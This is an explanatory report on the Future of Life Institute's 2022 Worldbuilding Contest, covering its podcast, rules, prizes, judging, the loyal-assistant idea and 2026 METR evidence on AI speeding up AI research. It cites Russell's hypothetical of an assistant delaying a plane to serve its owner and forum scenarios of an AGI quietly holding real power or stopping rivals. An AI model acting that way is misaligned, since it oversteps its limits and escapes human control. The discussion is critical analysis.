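# The Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest and the Podcast Episode That Introduced It

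## The episode and its case for imagining good futures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, ran the Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022. FLI invited teams from any country to imagine a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence exists and life is good, and offered up to $100,000 in prizes. Each entry, or worldbuild, had to be plausible, meaning believable and consistent though not necessarily the most likely outcome. It also had to be aspirational, meaning a world people would want to live in.

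On 9 February 2022, five weeks after entries opened, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a podcast episode to find more entrants. *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* lasts about half an hour. Much of it covers rules and deadlines, and the rest discusses why people who work on AI risks should spend time imagining good futures.

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, among them the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Its main subject has been existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse with no recovery. In the description of its podcast, the Future of Life Institute (2022) listed AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as its concerns, and grants, public education and political advocacy as its methods. Its open letter calling for a pause in AI development came after the contest.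 Filan (2025) mentioned that letter first when introducing an interview with Aguirre.

Lucas Perry hosted the episode and began by announcing that he was leaving the job and that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was looking for a successor. His guests were Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova, who led the contest. Aguirre was a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and a co-founder of FLI. He also co-founded the forecasting website Metaculus, though the exercise he was promoting is explicitly not forecasting. According to her FLI staff biography, Yelizarova studied computer science and communication at Stanford and did graduate research on how people behave in virtual simulations.

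### Worldbuilding and AGI

Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed, internally consistent fictitious world, including its history, politics and technology. Aguirre explains it through *Star Wars*. In the world behind the films' stories, the Force exists, travelling faster than light is easy, and AI is apparently very hard, since the robots never get past human level. Within those rules, the makers invented particular things, such as the desert planet Tatooine with its own politics and society, or the shape of a Star Destroyer. Viewers learn the rules well enough that a piece of *Star Trek* in the middle would surprise them. Novelists build worlds informally, Hollywood pays people to do it full time, and some universities teach it. Contest entrants would build possible versions of the real world and examine them for their own sake, rather than as settings for a film or novel.

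Yelizarova defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019), a briefing for an earlier exercise of the same kind, defined AGI more loosely, as systems that learn and reason flexibly across many domains, at varying levels of skill, and that could, for example, pass a hard Turing test or learn a new computer game as fast as a person. Aguirre says that AGI in the 2022 sense could do most jobs, including intellectual ones, and that productivity would soar. The ground rules nonetheless kept much of 2045 close to the present, which some early readers thought was impossible in a world with AGI.

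### The argument from goals

Aguirre starts with individuals, who have long-term goals, such as a career, a relationship or children, and act with those goals in mind. Someone who got up each morning and went through random motions would still have a life, but a very different one. Societies can have goals too, he says, though he thinks they have set fewer of them lately. The common attitude is that capitalism and technology take their own course and everyone else has to endure the results. Aguirre calls this a disempowered way to look at the world, because people make the decisions that shape technology, and those decisions have consequences.

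Aguirre argues that a society trying to steer its future should still aim to avoid disaster, but also needs a picture of the future it wants. "No climate catastrophe, no AI catastrophe, no engineered plague" describes an enormous range of worlds, and gives little help in choosing among them or deciding what to start on now. He concedes that people will not get the future they picture, since the world is too unpredictable. He claims only that people who aim at a goal tend to end up nearer to it than people who have none.

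Aguirre compares this to parenting. Parents keep their children safe by imagining every terrible thing that could happen to them, from traffic to lions. But a parent who imagined only dangers would overlook the child's opportunities and never weigh risks against benefits. He thinks public imagination about the future has become lopsided in the same way, with a great deal of creative effort going into dystopias and very little into good futures.

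The Future of Life Institute had made this case before. In an earlier podcast, *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), Tegmark complained that people put so much effort into making technology powerful that they neglect how to steer it and where to go with it.

The weakest step in the argument is from persons to societies. A person who wants to become a doctor can apply to medical school, but a society has no single will to form a goal and nobody in a position to carry it out. Yelizarova comes close to this difficulty when Perry asks what she would add. She says that people disagree about which future they want, and that even agreeing on one is a "huge, huge challenge". She treats the contest as a way to hear many answers, so she wants entrants from outside FLI's usual circle: scientists, policy researchers, artists and writers. That is sensible, but the contest could then deliver only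 a collection of futures that different people like, which would help a society choose a goal without settling the choice.

Yelizarova also argues that a hopeful world is harder to invent than a bad one, because a detailed good future has to contain answers to the hardest problems of the present. A writer who imagines a future without pandemics has to explain how people prevented them, which is harder than writing that a pandemic killed half of humanity. She sees that difficulty as the value of the exercise. She also says that books and films have bombarded people with dystopia. She suspects that this affects how they think about the future and whether they bother to work towards a better one, though she gives no evidence for it.

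Aguirre gives two reasons for writing fiction instead of simply discussing what AI policy should achieve. First, people who reason forward from the present tend to make small adjustments to it, while a jump to 2045 forces them to accept that a lot will be different. Second, abstract discussion lets people skip details. Someone can write "There will be self-driving cars" without thinking further, but a story about one person's day in which they ride in one makes the writer work out who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car reports on its passenger or keeps the journey private. Aguirre seems right about what people usually do, though a transport lawyer could reach the same questions without fiction.

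### The 2019 summit and the loyal assistant

The question of whether a car spies on its passenger is a small version of the idea that Aguirre offers as his main evidence that worldbuilding works. The idea goes back to the Augmented Intelligence Summit, which FLI held with three partner organisations in Scotts Valley, California, from 28 to 31 March 2019. On FLI's web page for the event, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, the organisers described it as an experiment. They hypothesised that a mixed group could develop a shared, concrete and realistic vision of a good future with AI, and that this vision could inform policy, industry and research.

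Aguirre recalls 40 to 50 people attending. *AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) set out a schedule that began with small groups inventing a character and a day in that character's life. The next day, each group described one system of the imagined world, such as healthcare or education, and then "red teams" attacked that world while "blue teams" defended it. Role-play followed, and the last sessions were for proposing real projects. The setting, "Earth 2045", closely resembled the one FLI later gave contest entrants. Earth 2045 had AGI under human control and three centres of power in the US, Europe and China, but also serious troubles, including mass job displacement and AI-assisted attacks that had killed people.

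Aguirre says in the episode that the idea of fiduciary AI assistants came out of this. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, has a legal duty to act in another person's interest. A fiduciary assistant would owe its user the same duty and would not secretly work for another company. He says the idea led to two published papers, and that he and his colleagues would not necessarily have thought along those lines otherwise.

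He does not name the papers, but two fit the description. Aguirre wrote both with Gaia Dempsey, an entrepreneur who had helped organise the summit, the law professor Harry Surden and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) begins with assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A user who asks for a product assumes the results are the best available, but the software may favour whatever earns its maker the most. The authors call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise such conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones visible and put the user's interests first. They think disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies would either hide the notice in terms of use that nobody reads or show it so often that people dismiss it without looking, as they do with European privacy notices.

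The paper is most concrete about money. If a company earns more when its assistant steers a purchase one way, the conflict of interest returns. Aguirre and colleagues therefore want revenue to depend only on people using the assistant, not on what it does for them. Apple could include the cost of a loyal Siri in the price of an iPhone, or a company could charge a subscription, though they worry that mainly richer people might then be able to afford loyalty. They doubt that market demand alone would make loyalty the norm, since consumers have often preferred speed or a low price to privacy. They also consider legal routes, including new legislation and consumer-protection law, under which regulators could treat a hidden conflict of interest as a deceptive practice. They admit that courts would struggle to define a user's "best interest", particularly when the user wants incompatible things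 or something that harms others.

They also take up an objection from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who spoke at the summit. Russell imagines a man who has booked two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and the other with a visiting secretary-general. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Their reply to Russell is that real loyalty includes the user's own manners and regard for other people, within some hard ethical limits. This answer works for a considerate user, but they acknowledge that it does little when the user has no such regard.

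In *AI Loyalty by Design*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) widen the question to AI systems that act as doctors, lawyers and therapists, and ask whom such systems work for. They want designers to build in loyalty from the start where a role calls for a high degree of it. They also discuss governance that would encourage loyalty and, in some contexts, require it.

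Recent work still discusses the idea. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues for a duty of loyalty covering AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It cites both papers, as does *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* examines conflicts of interest in the agents that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others have put into browsers and apps since early 2025.

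The fiduciary assistant is a good idea associated with the summit, but it is less clear how much credit worldbuilding deserves for it, because FLI had already included the assistant in the world it gave participants. FLI's briefing even specified that, if asked to help with an obvious crime, the assistant would refuse and try to dissuade its owner, but would not report the owner to anyone. In the briefing's timeline, a company introduced such assistants in 2029, and the EU and US adopted standards for them in 2032. Gronlund had asked participants to read all this before they arrived. The organisers may well have reached the idea by worldbuilding, since writing the briefing was itself an exercise in building a world. But that would be evidence for having a few specialists prepare a scenario, which is different from inviting the public to send in theirs.

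Others had already put forward similar ideas. Legal scholars had proposed regulating large technology companies as "information fiduciaries", which Aguirre and his co-authors discuss and try to improve on. Dempsey had said in FLI's December 2018 podcast that technology works best when it serves people's deeper interests and not just its maker's commercial interests. Perhaps the four authors would have arrived at the idea of loyal assistants without the summit. Aguirre is better placed than anyone to judge that, but he was also an organiser of the summit and was promoting its successor at the time, and he reports one success without saying how many of the summit's other ideas led to nothing.

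### What FLI wanted from the contest

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had announced the contest in January 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation. In the post, FLI objected to its reputation as an "existential risk organisation". It wrote that half of its mission was to reduce large-scale risks and the other half was to see that powerful technologies benefit all life on Earth. It then listed four goals.

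- **Hopeful thinking.** FLI wanted entrants, its own staff and eventually a wider public to think about the future in more positive terms. It was considering work with screenwriters and film-makers to turn winning entries into fiction.
- **Policy ideas.** Entrants had to explain how their worlds had kept AGI safe and avoided an arms race, and FLI hoped to find proposals there that it could investigate, advocate or fund. As precedent it said that several of its policy initiatives were "born" at the 2019 summit, without naming them.
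- **New collaborators.** FLI was looking for technical and policy people whom it would not otherwise meet, and for creative people, of whom it knew too few.
- **Better messaging.** FLI hoped that the winning worldbuilds would help it to talk about AI in public.

The messaging goal reflects FLI's concern about vivid warnings. They can make people take a technology's dangers seriously, but according to FLI, once people can easily picture a disaster, they react to its possibility and stop asking how probable it is. They may then turn against the technology altogether, which FLI did not want, given the other half of its mission.

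A standard remedy is to pair the warning with solutions and something positive. FLI argued that solutions alone are not enough. People who are told that much can be done to make a disaster less likely still face some risk, and they have been given no reason to accept any. Only a worthwhile benefit could give them one. FLI admitted that it found positive messages about AGI hard to write, because too few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain.

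These goals do not all call for the same kind of entry. A worldbuild meant for hopeful thinking and messaging has to make people want the future it describes, while one meant for policy has to be right about the obstacles, which an attractive story can easily pass over. Yelizarova said in the episode that FLI was "not pushing for any particular future" and was mostly collecting suggestions. In the same answer she said that storytelling can persuade people that certain futures are worth working towards. FLI hoped to put the worldbuilds in the hands of storytellers, she said, and somebody would have to choose which ones to give them.

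## The contest's rules, prizes and judging

FLI required every entrant to accept seven facts about 2045, which the organisers called ground rules, and to invent a history that led to them. In the institute's podcast episode, Yelizarova and Aguirre took turns explaining the rules.

### The seven ground rules

1. The year is 2045. Yelizarova said that most listeners could expect to be alive then, which makes the year easy to imagine. In a very distant future a writer could reinvent almost everything.
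2. AGI has existed for at least five years. AI is one of FLI's main subjects, and the organisers wanted it at the centre of every world.
3. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. Someone who knew more about medicine than about AI could therefore write about what AI did to medicine.
4. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. This excluded both a single world government and a world broken into countless small powers. Aguirre could imagine either, but wanted entrants to start from something familiar.
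5. India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players, though Aguirre added that they are not yet quite as central.
6. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, despite ongoing challenges. Aguirre thought this partly conservative and partly optimistic. His examples of what had not happened were a nuclear war between the US and Russia and a new pandemic that killed half of humanity.
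7. The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright. Aguirre remarked that fictional dystopias mostly begin as somebody's attempt at a utopia, so a writer has to unlearn a habit to describe a good world without irony.

Most of these rules keep 2045 close to 2022, so that AI is the main thing that changes. If every entrant had also redrawn the world's borders, readers would have struggled to tell which differences came from AI. Replying to a reader under the Future of Life Institute's launch post, one of the organisers called this approach "varying one thing at a time" and said that FLI was not claiming such a world was the most likely. The organiser hoped that later exercises would start from more radical assumptions.

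On 21 January 2022, FLI added another reason for the rules to the post. FLI wanted the rules to focus entrants on how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives, because it expected people to face those problems in the near future.

Aguirre admitted in the episode that the rules are in "tension", because AGI changes almost everything about work but the great powers in 2045 are the same as in 2022. He left entrants to resolve this. They had to explain how people had kept control of AGI, why it had not made the world completely different, and which events and institutions had made that possible.

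Entrants needed to explain separately how AGI stayed under control and why the world remained familiar. An AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still upset the balance between the US and China within a year, if its owners wanted that or got rich fast enough. So an entrant who had solved the safety problem still needed something to slow the change, such as an agreement to hold the technology back or a technical limit on what it could do.

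### What an entry contained

Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for every year. An event could be an invention, a new institution or an international agreement, and a data point could be a change in GDP or life expectancy.

FLI accepted incomplete timelines, but it disadvantaged entries that covered fewer than 23 years in the judging and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten. Read literally, this rule allowed an entrant to skip one year without penalty.

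The second part was a pair of short stories, each 750 to 1,000 words long and following one person through a day in 2045. The stories could share a main character and could be set anywhere in the world.

For the third part, entrants answered 14 prompts. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | What entrants had to explain |
|---|---|
| Safety and control | How AGI has stayed safe and under control, "at least so far" |
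| Distribution of AI capability | Whether one system is far more powerful than the rest, or a few are, or many are about equal |
| Arms races | How the world avoided major AI arms races and wars |
| Political power | Who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China, and how AI changed that; how countries changed the way they govern new technologies |
| Inequality | Whether wealth is more or less equal than in 2022, and by how much; how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% live |
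| Institutions and inventions | One new social institution and one new technology other than AI that shaped this world |
| Uses of AI | One major problem that AI solved; one sector that it transformed |
| Human rights | Which rights the US respects better and which it respects worse than in 2022; the same for a second country |
| Fulfilment | A notable trend in how people find it |

Several prompts made vague answers difficult. For the one on wealth, entrants had to compare Gini coefficients, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The prompts on rights covered what had become worse as well as what had improved, so entrants could not easily present 2045 as better in every way.

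Each answer had to stay under 250 words, except the one on national decision-making, which could run to 500. Entrants therefore had as much room to explain how humanity kept AGI under control as to explain how AI changed tourism, one of the sectors FLI suggested. The 250-word limit seems short for a contest that hoped to find policy ideas, because a writer can name a safety measure and say who enforced it in that space, but can hardly show that it would have worked.

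The last part of the entry was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, video or song. Entrants had to make it after the contest opened on 1 January 2022, and video or music could last no more than five minutes. Yelizarova said the contest asked for a non-text piece because the rest of the entry was already so heavy on writing.

Some potential entrants disliked this requirement. In a comment under the launch post, one wrote that they were confident in their writing but had no talent for anything else and would find the attempt embarrassing. Another planned to try prompts in an AI image generator until it produced something decent. A third suggested that FLI have one artist illustrate all the published worlds, as a publisher might for a book of linked stories. Others replied that pictures and music would reach people who do not read fiction, and that the rule seemed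 meant to make people collaborate.

FLI wanted the four parts to fit together, with the stories, for example, mentioning or explaining institutions and technologies from the answers. If an entrant wrote that a treaty prevented an arms race, the timeline would need the year governments signed it and earlier events that could have led them to negotiate. If the treaty created inspectors, one of the stories could follow an inspector at work, and the writer would have to decide what she inspects and what happens when a company refuses to let her in. Similarly, an answer in which the poorest fifth of humanity lives to 95 would look odd beside a timeline where life expectancy hardly changes.

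This tests whether an entry is consistent, but not whether it is realistic. A writer can remove a contradiction by changing whichever part is easiest to change, without comparing the result with how governments or companies behave. For example, all four parts of an entry can include a treaty that China would never sign, so readers had to judge whether it was plausible.

### The prizes

FLI offered 18 ranked prizes. Judges could also give up to five discretionary prizes for anything they liked, such as a wonderful film attached to an otherwise unsuccessful entry.

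| Prize | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Discretionary | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |

The ranked prizes add up to $60,000, and the discretionary ones bring the total to $70,000. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) advertised "$100,000 plus", and the episode advertised "up to $100,000". These figures are higher because of a bonus for teams. Aguirre said that FLI would double the prize for a team of five. If every winner were a team of five, FLI would pay out $140,000, the maximum given in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*'s *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022).

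First prize was $20,000 for an individual and $40,000 for a team of five. If the team split its prize evenly, each member would receive $8,000, compared with $4,000 from a fixed $20,000 prize. Aguirre explained that a fixed prize discourages people from sharing it, and he expected teams to be more productive and have more fun.

Teamwork still cost a strong entrant money. Considering only the first prize, joining a team of five made financial sense if it made winning at least two and a half times as likely, or five times as likely if the prize had been the same for teams of any size. The case for joining a team was better for weaker entrants, though not overwhelming. Someone who would have won a $1,000 fourth prize alone would get $4,000 from a five-person team that came second, but only $800 from one that came third.

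The entry format probably encouraged teamwork more than the bonus did. Few people can write fiction, reason about the politics of three great powers and also make a good video, so a lone writer had reason to look for an artist to help with the media piece. FLI helped by offering workshops and running a Discord server where people could find teammates.

As Aguirre described it, the bonus had a loophole. A lone author could double the prize by adding four friends in name only, and the five could then divide the money however they liked. It is also unclear whether teams larger than five could receive a bigger bonus. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge entered a team of seven with another research centre. The reported maximum of $140,000 suggests that FLI did not go beyond doubling, in which case a first prize split equally among seven people would have been about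 $5,700 each.

### How the judging worked

Entries closed on 15 April 2022, as planned. According to the *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), reviewers went through all the applications, then passed the best ones to a panel of judges. FLI announced 20 finalists and five honourable mentions in May, roughly on schedule.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on nanotechnology, longevity and other technologies, said in its newsletter that its president, Allison Duettmann, was one of the judges. FLI did not name the other judges in its newsletters or on the contest page.

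The judges were looking for worlds that were plausible and aspirational. FLI says on its *Worldbuilding competition* page that a plausible world need not be probable, and that this freedom allowed entrants to be as hopeful as possible. It does not define "aspirational" there, but Yelizarova told *IEEE Spectrum* that FLI was not pushing utopia and only wanted futures that people could work towards.

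The launch post, the contest page and FLI's newsletters from those months contain no scoring scheme, so it is unclear how the judges compared a believable but slightly dull world with an attractive one that had holes in it, or how much a brilliant video could make up for a thin timeline. FLI also did not quantify the "disadvantage" for incomplete timelines. It was more open about a later competition for explaining the risks of superintelligence to the public. *Superintelligence Imagined* reports that nine judges voted on those entries under three criteria.

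FLI put all 20 finalists' worlds online, each with a feedback form. In *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) asked readers which worlds they found plausible and which aspirational, and said he expected everyone to have a different opinion. The comments went to FLI, the judges and the entrants. Yelizarova had said in the episode that the judges would use the comments to rank the finalists, but she did not say how much the comments would count.

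Finalists could also ask for support. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to send FLI their feedback and recommended four worlds, including his own, which he cheerfully called the best. He said clearly that he was a contestant. But comments gathered this way partly reflect how many people a finalist can reach, and the forum's readers were not the broad public FLI hoped to hear from.

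The public stage had a limited effect because FLI had 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists. Almost every finalist could expect some money, and public comments could mainly affect whether it was $1,000 or $20,000. The choice of finalists mattered more, and the reviewers and judges had already made it without outside comment.

FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June. By late May the Foresight Institute was telling its readers to expect them in late June, and the results came out on 30 June. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) and a notice by The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research group that had also reached the final, both carry that date. In *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) described the screening and judging as extensive but did not explain the delay of about two weeks.

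## Whether a plausible world could satisfy the rules

Many of the comments under the Future of Life Institute's launch post dispute a pair of ground rules, that by 2045 AGI has existed for at least five years and that AI is still transforming the world "sector by sector". One commenter expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a couple of years of AGI, along with a singularity, after which technological change is too fast and deep for people to foresee its results. On that view, no plausible story could obey the rules. Another commenter found it strange that AGI should arrive without any surprising upset in who holds power.

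### Five years after AGI

An organiser who admitted partial responsibility for the two rules replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". The organiser wanted to vary one thing at a time, and added that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that it would last more than 60 months.

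A commenter doubted the 20% figure, since people who expect a singularity have little reason to collect points on a forecasting site when those points would mean nothing afterwards. The organiser answered that Metaculus users can forecast without tying up any assets, and that many of its best forecasters knew the arguments well. The commenter conceded the first point but still worried that forecasters had no track record on such distant events. Even if the figure is right, the rule describes a minority case, which is plausible enough for the contest but not likely enough to plan around.

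Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to satisfy the rule. Because "AGI" is a vague term, an entrant who did not expect a very fast takeoff could use it for the AI that exists seven years before the singularity, then write about society two years before the singularity. A commenter called Czynski replied that this would not help, because if AI were improving itself even slowly, geopolitics would be in turmoil and many industries would be changing at once. Czynski thought the rules described "no takeoff at all".

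Shah then worked through the numbers. He used a common definition of slow takeoff, on which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, which he put at roughly twice the current rate. Suppose that growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and that an entrant dates AGI to that moment. AI that can double the growth rate is quite powerful, so the label seems fair. The shortest schedule then looks like this:

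| Years after AGI | Stage | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Rest of the eight-year doubling | about 9% |
| 4 to 6 | First two-year doubling | about 41% |
| 6 onwards | First half-year doubling, followed by the singularity | about 300% |

More than six years therefore pass between AGI and the singularity, and the rules needed only five.

The calculation only just works. On this schedule, the economy is already a year into its two-year doubling five years after AGI. If the US entered that stage two years before China did, its economy would grow by about two thirds relative to China's in those two years. The "steady, if uneasy" balance in the rules would probably not survive that shift.

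Czynski similarly answered that an eight-year doubling seemed implausible once AI was improving itself, and that even if it happened, the disruption would be massive. Shah had shown only that the dates could fit, which left open whether the politics could. One commenter put the chance of avoiding unexpected power upsets above 5% but declined to argue the point in the thread.

In a longer comment, Czynski traced the rules to a view of AI associated with the economist Robin Hanson, in which progress is gradual and many developers borrow from each other, so many AGIs of similar ability exist soon after the first. Czynski thought past progress contradicted this view, because most major achievements had come from one company, DeepMind. That evidence is now out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI also build leading models. Czynski also expected a self-improving AGI to transform the world within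 months, and probably within weeks. The organiser replied that many imaginable scenarios fitted the rules and that it was very hard to assign them accurate probabilities.

Slowness could also be deliberate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked whether FLI would accept a world in which AGI already has mature technology but releases it gradually, because humans have asked it not to shock them. In that world, the AGI holds the real power but leaves many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people want those governments to matter, and it increasingly does the same for African and South American governments. Such a world would satisfy every rule about the balance of power, at least nominally.

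Wagner, who had no connection with FLI and later became a finalist, replied that Kokotajlo was already doing the work the contest called for. An organiser agreed with most of Wagner's comment. So the rules were looser than they looked, though a world in which governments keep their roles only because an AI lets them differs from the balance of power that Aguirre described in the podcast.

Wagner suggested another version, in which the owner of a perfectly obedient superintelligence could ask it for 15% economic growth a year for 30 years and a little manipulation of public opinion to prevent wars. Czynski objected that other developers would not hold back, so if the first AGI did so little, the second or third would overturn everything. Another commenter thought a true AGI could quietly stop its rivals. This seems possible, but it makes the world less attractive. The economy would also grow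 to about 66 times its original size over the 30 years, which is not obviously a gentle pace.

### The "easy mode" objection

Kokotajlo accepted the requirement that the future be good. His main criticism was about how people would use the stories. Whether the future is good depends partly on things that nobody can do much about. His examples were the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend) and the chance of a "warning shot", an early accident that alerts people before a worse one. A writer who needs a happy ending will choose a convenient value for each. The stories will then be unrealistic in ways that no policy can correct, and people who aim for them will fail.

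He asked readers to imagine that it is January 2020 and they are preparing for COVID by collecting optimistic stories in which few people die and the economy hardly suffers. Writers would invent a virus less infectious and less deadly than the real one, masks and vaccines that worked better, and a public that complied more with lockdowns. A government relying on these stories might impose a lockdown harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus. It would see no need for a harsher lockdown because the mild one had worked in the stories.

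As a remedy, Kokotajlo proposed that entrants separate luck from action by starting with realistic background conditions and then describing what people do to reach a good result. The actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for them, but he considered it cheating to make alignment easy. He suggested that FLI explain this to entrants and have judges mark down those who played "on easy mode". He thought it even more important to warn anyone who might later use the entries as a guide.

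The organiser "totally" agreed that good outcomes were interesting when people brought them about, and said FLI would consider changing the rules. Wagner also called the criticism fair. He expected writers to skip over alignment by saying it had turned out to be surprisingly easy, though he did not think this ruined the contest. He suggested that FLI balance it with a second contest about how everything could go horribly wrong.

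The reason FLI gave for the rules, which it added to the post on 21 January, came close to what Kokotajlo wanted, but the post still did not require realistic background conditions or penalise convenient ones. Stricter judging could not have fully solved the problem either, because FLI required every entrant to assume that the world stays recognisable for five years after AGI. In Kokotajlo's terms, that is already an easy setting unless the entrant explains who slowed things down and how.

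### The charge of propaganda

Czynski objected to the whole project, calling it harmful for people to think more positively about the future if the positive picture is false. Czynski also considered fiction poor evidence for choosing policies, and fiction written under unrealistic constraints even worse. The comment draws on the essay *Eutopia is Scary*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that Benjamin Franklin might agree that life has improved since his time, but that the present would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. Czynski concluded that a truly good future would frighten people today, so a familiar and pleasant 2045 could only mislead them. Kokotajlo agreed with the charge of propaganda, and said he would support the contest enthusiastically without its unrealistic constraints.

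Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not humanity's final state. He also argued that there must be an honest description that makes a good future sound good. Otherwise its supporters would have to hide their plans, lie about them, or describe them so frighteningly that the public would demand a different future. Czynski countered that such a description might not exist, because people in a good future might be so different from present-day humans that nothing in current language would make their lives sound appealing.

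Wagner's better argument was about probability. If AGI had a 70% chance of ending in disaster and a 30% chance of going well, he wrote, a story about the 30% would be fine. If the outcome had a 0.001% chance, he would worry about misleading readers. His example was a communist revolution in the US in which hardly anyone is hurt and central planning finally works. Even then, he thought, a story that tried to find the most peaceful route to such a system would be more useful than a fantasy. He compared it to a start-up's plan to build a private rocket, fund a larger one with NASA contracts, earn money from satellite internet and then colonise Mars. The plan is unlikely and very specific, but it gives people something to work towards.

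This answers the accusation of lying, since FLI wrote in the launch post that worldbuilding "is not prediction", and an entrant who describes an unlikely goal as a goal isn't deceiving anyone. The comparison with a start-up is less convincing, because a rocket company chooses its own next step and soon finds out whether it works, while no entrant could choose how hard alignment would be. A story can therefore state a goal honestly and still be a bad plan, as Kokotajlo had warned. If film-makers turn the entries into fiction, as FLI hoped, audiences who have never read the rules may also miss the disclaimer.

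Wagner himself saw another risk of dishonesty. The most plausible path to a peaceful 2045 might be one that FLI was unwilling to publish, such as a small secret group at one company controlling the first AGI. Entrants would then write about governments cooperating to manage AI, even if they thought this less likely to work. Nobody in the thread had an answer to this. Wagner persuaded Kokotajlo on other points, and Kokotajlo wrote that they were now "basically on the same page". Czynski still insisted that no real AGI scenario could meet the rules.

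### The pace of AI in November 2026

The disputed rule is about the years after AGI, so nobody can test it directly yet. But there is now much better evidence about how AI is progressing toward AGI, including two reports from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models were still improving rapidly but were becoming harder to measure. The models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement.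 For example, Newsroom America reported that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. AGI had not arrived under Yelizarova's definition, which covers every task.

Time horizons are also an uneven measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Performance on real work may also lag behind measured time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

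The other report bears more directly on takeoff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

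If METR is right, AI is already helping to improve AI, and the great powers are still the ones in FLI's rules. Czynski's claim that self-improvement "on any scale" would rule out such a world now looks too strong. But the acceleration is only about a year old, and people disagree about where it leads. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report.

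Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious. He thought it "pretty clear" that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he was unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating. More research labour helps only if there is enough computing power to test the resulting ideas. He took the recent speed-up as evidence against the strictest version of this bottleneck, since in his view labour had accelerated and computing power had not.

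Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed that last step. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He used a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling labour speeds up progress by only about 46%, and doubling the pace of progress takes about three and a half times the labour. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, and a shortage of compute could still slow a takeoff.

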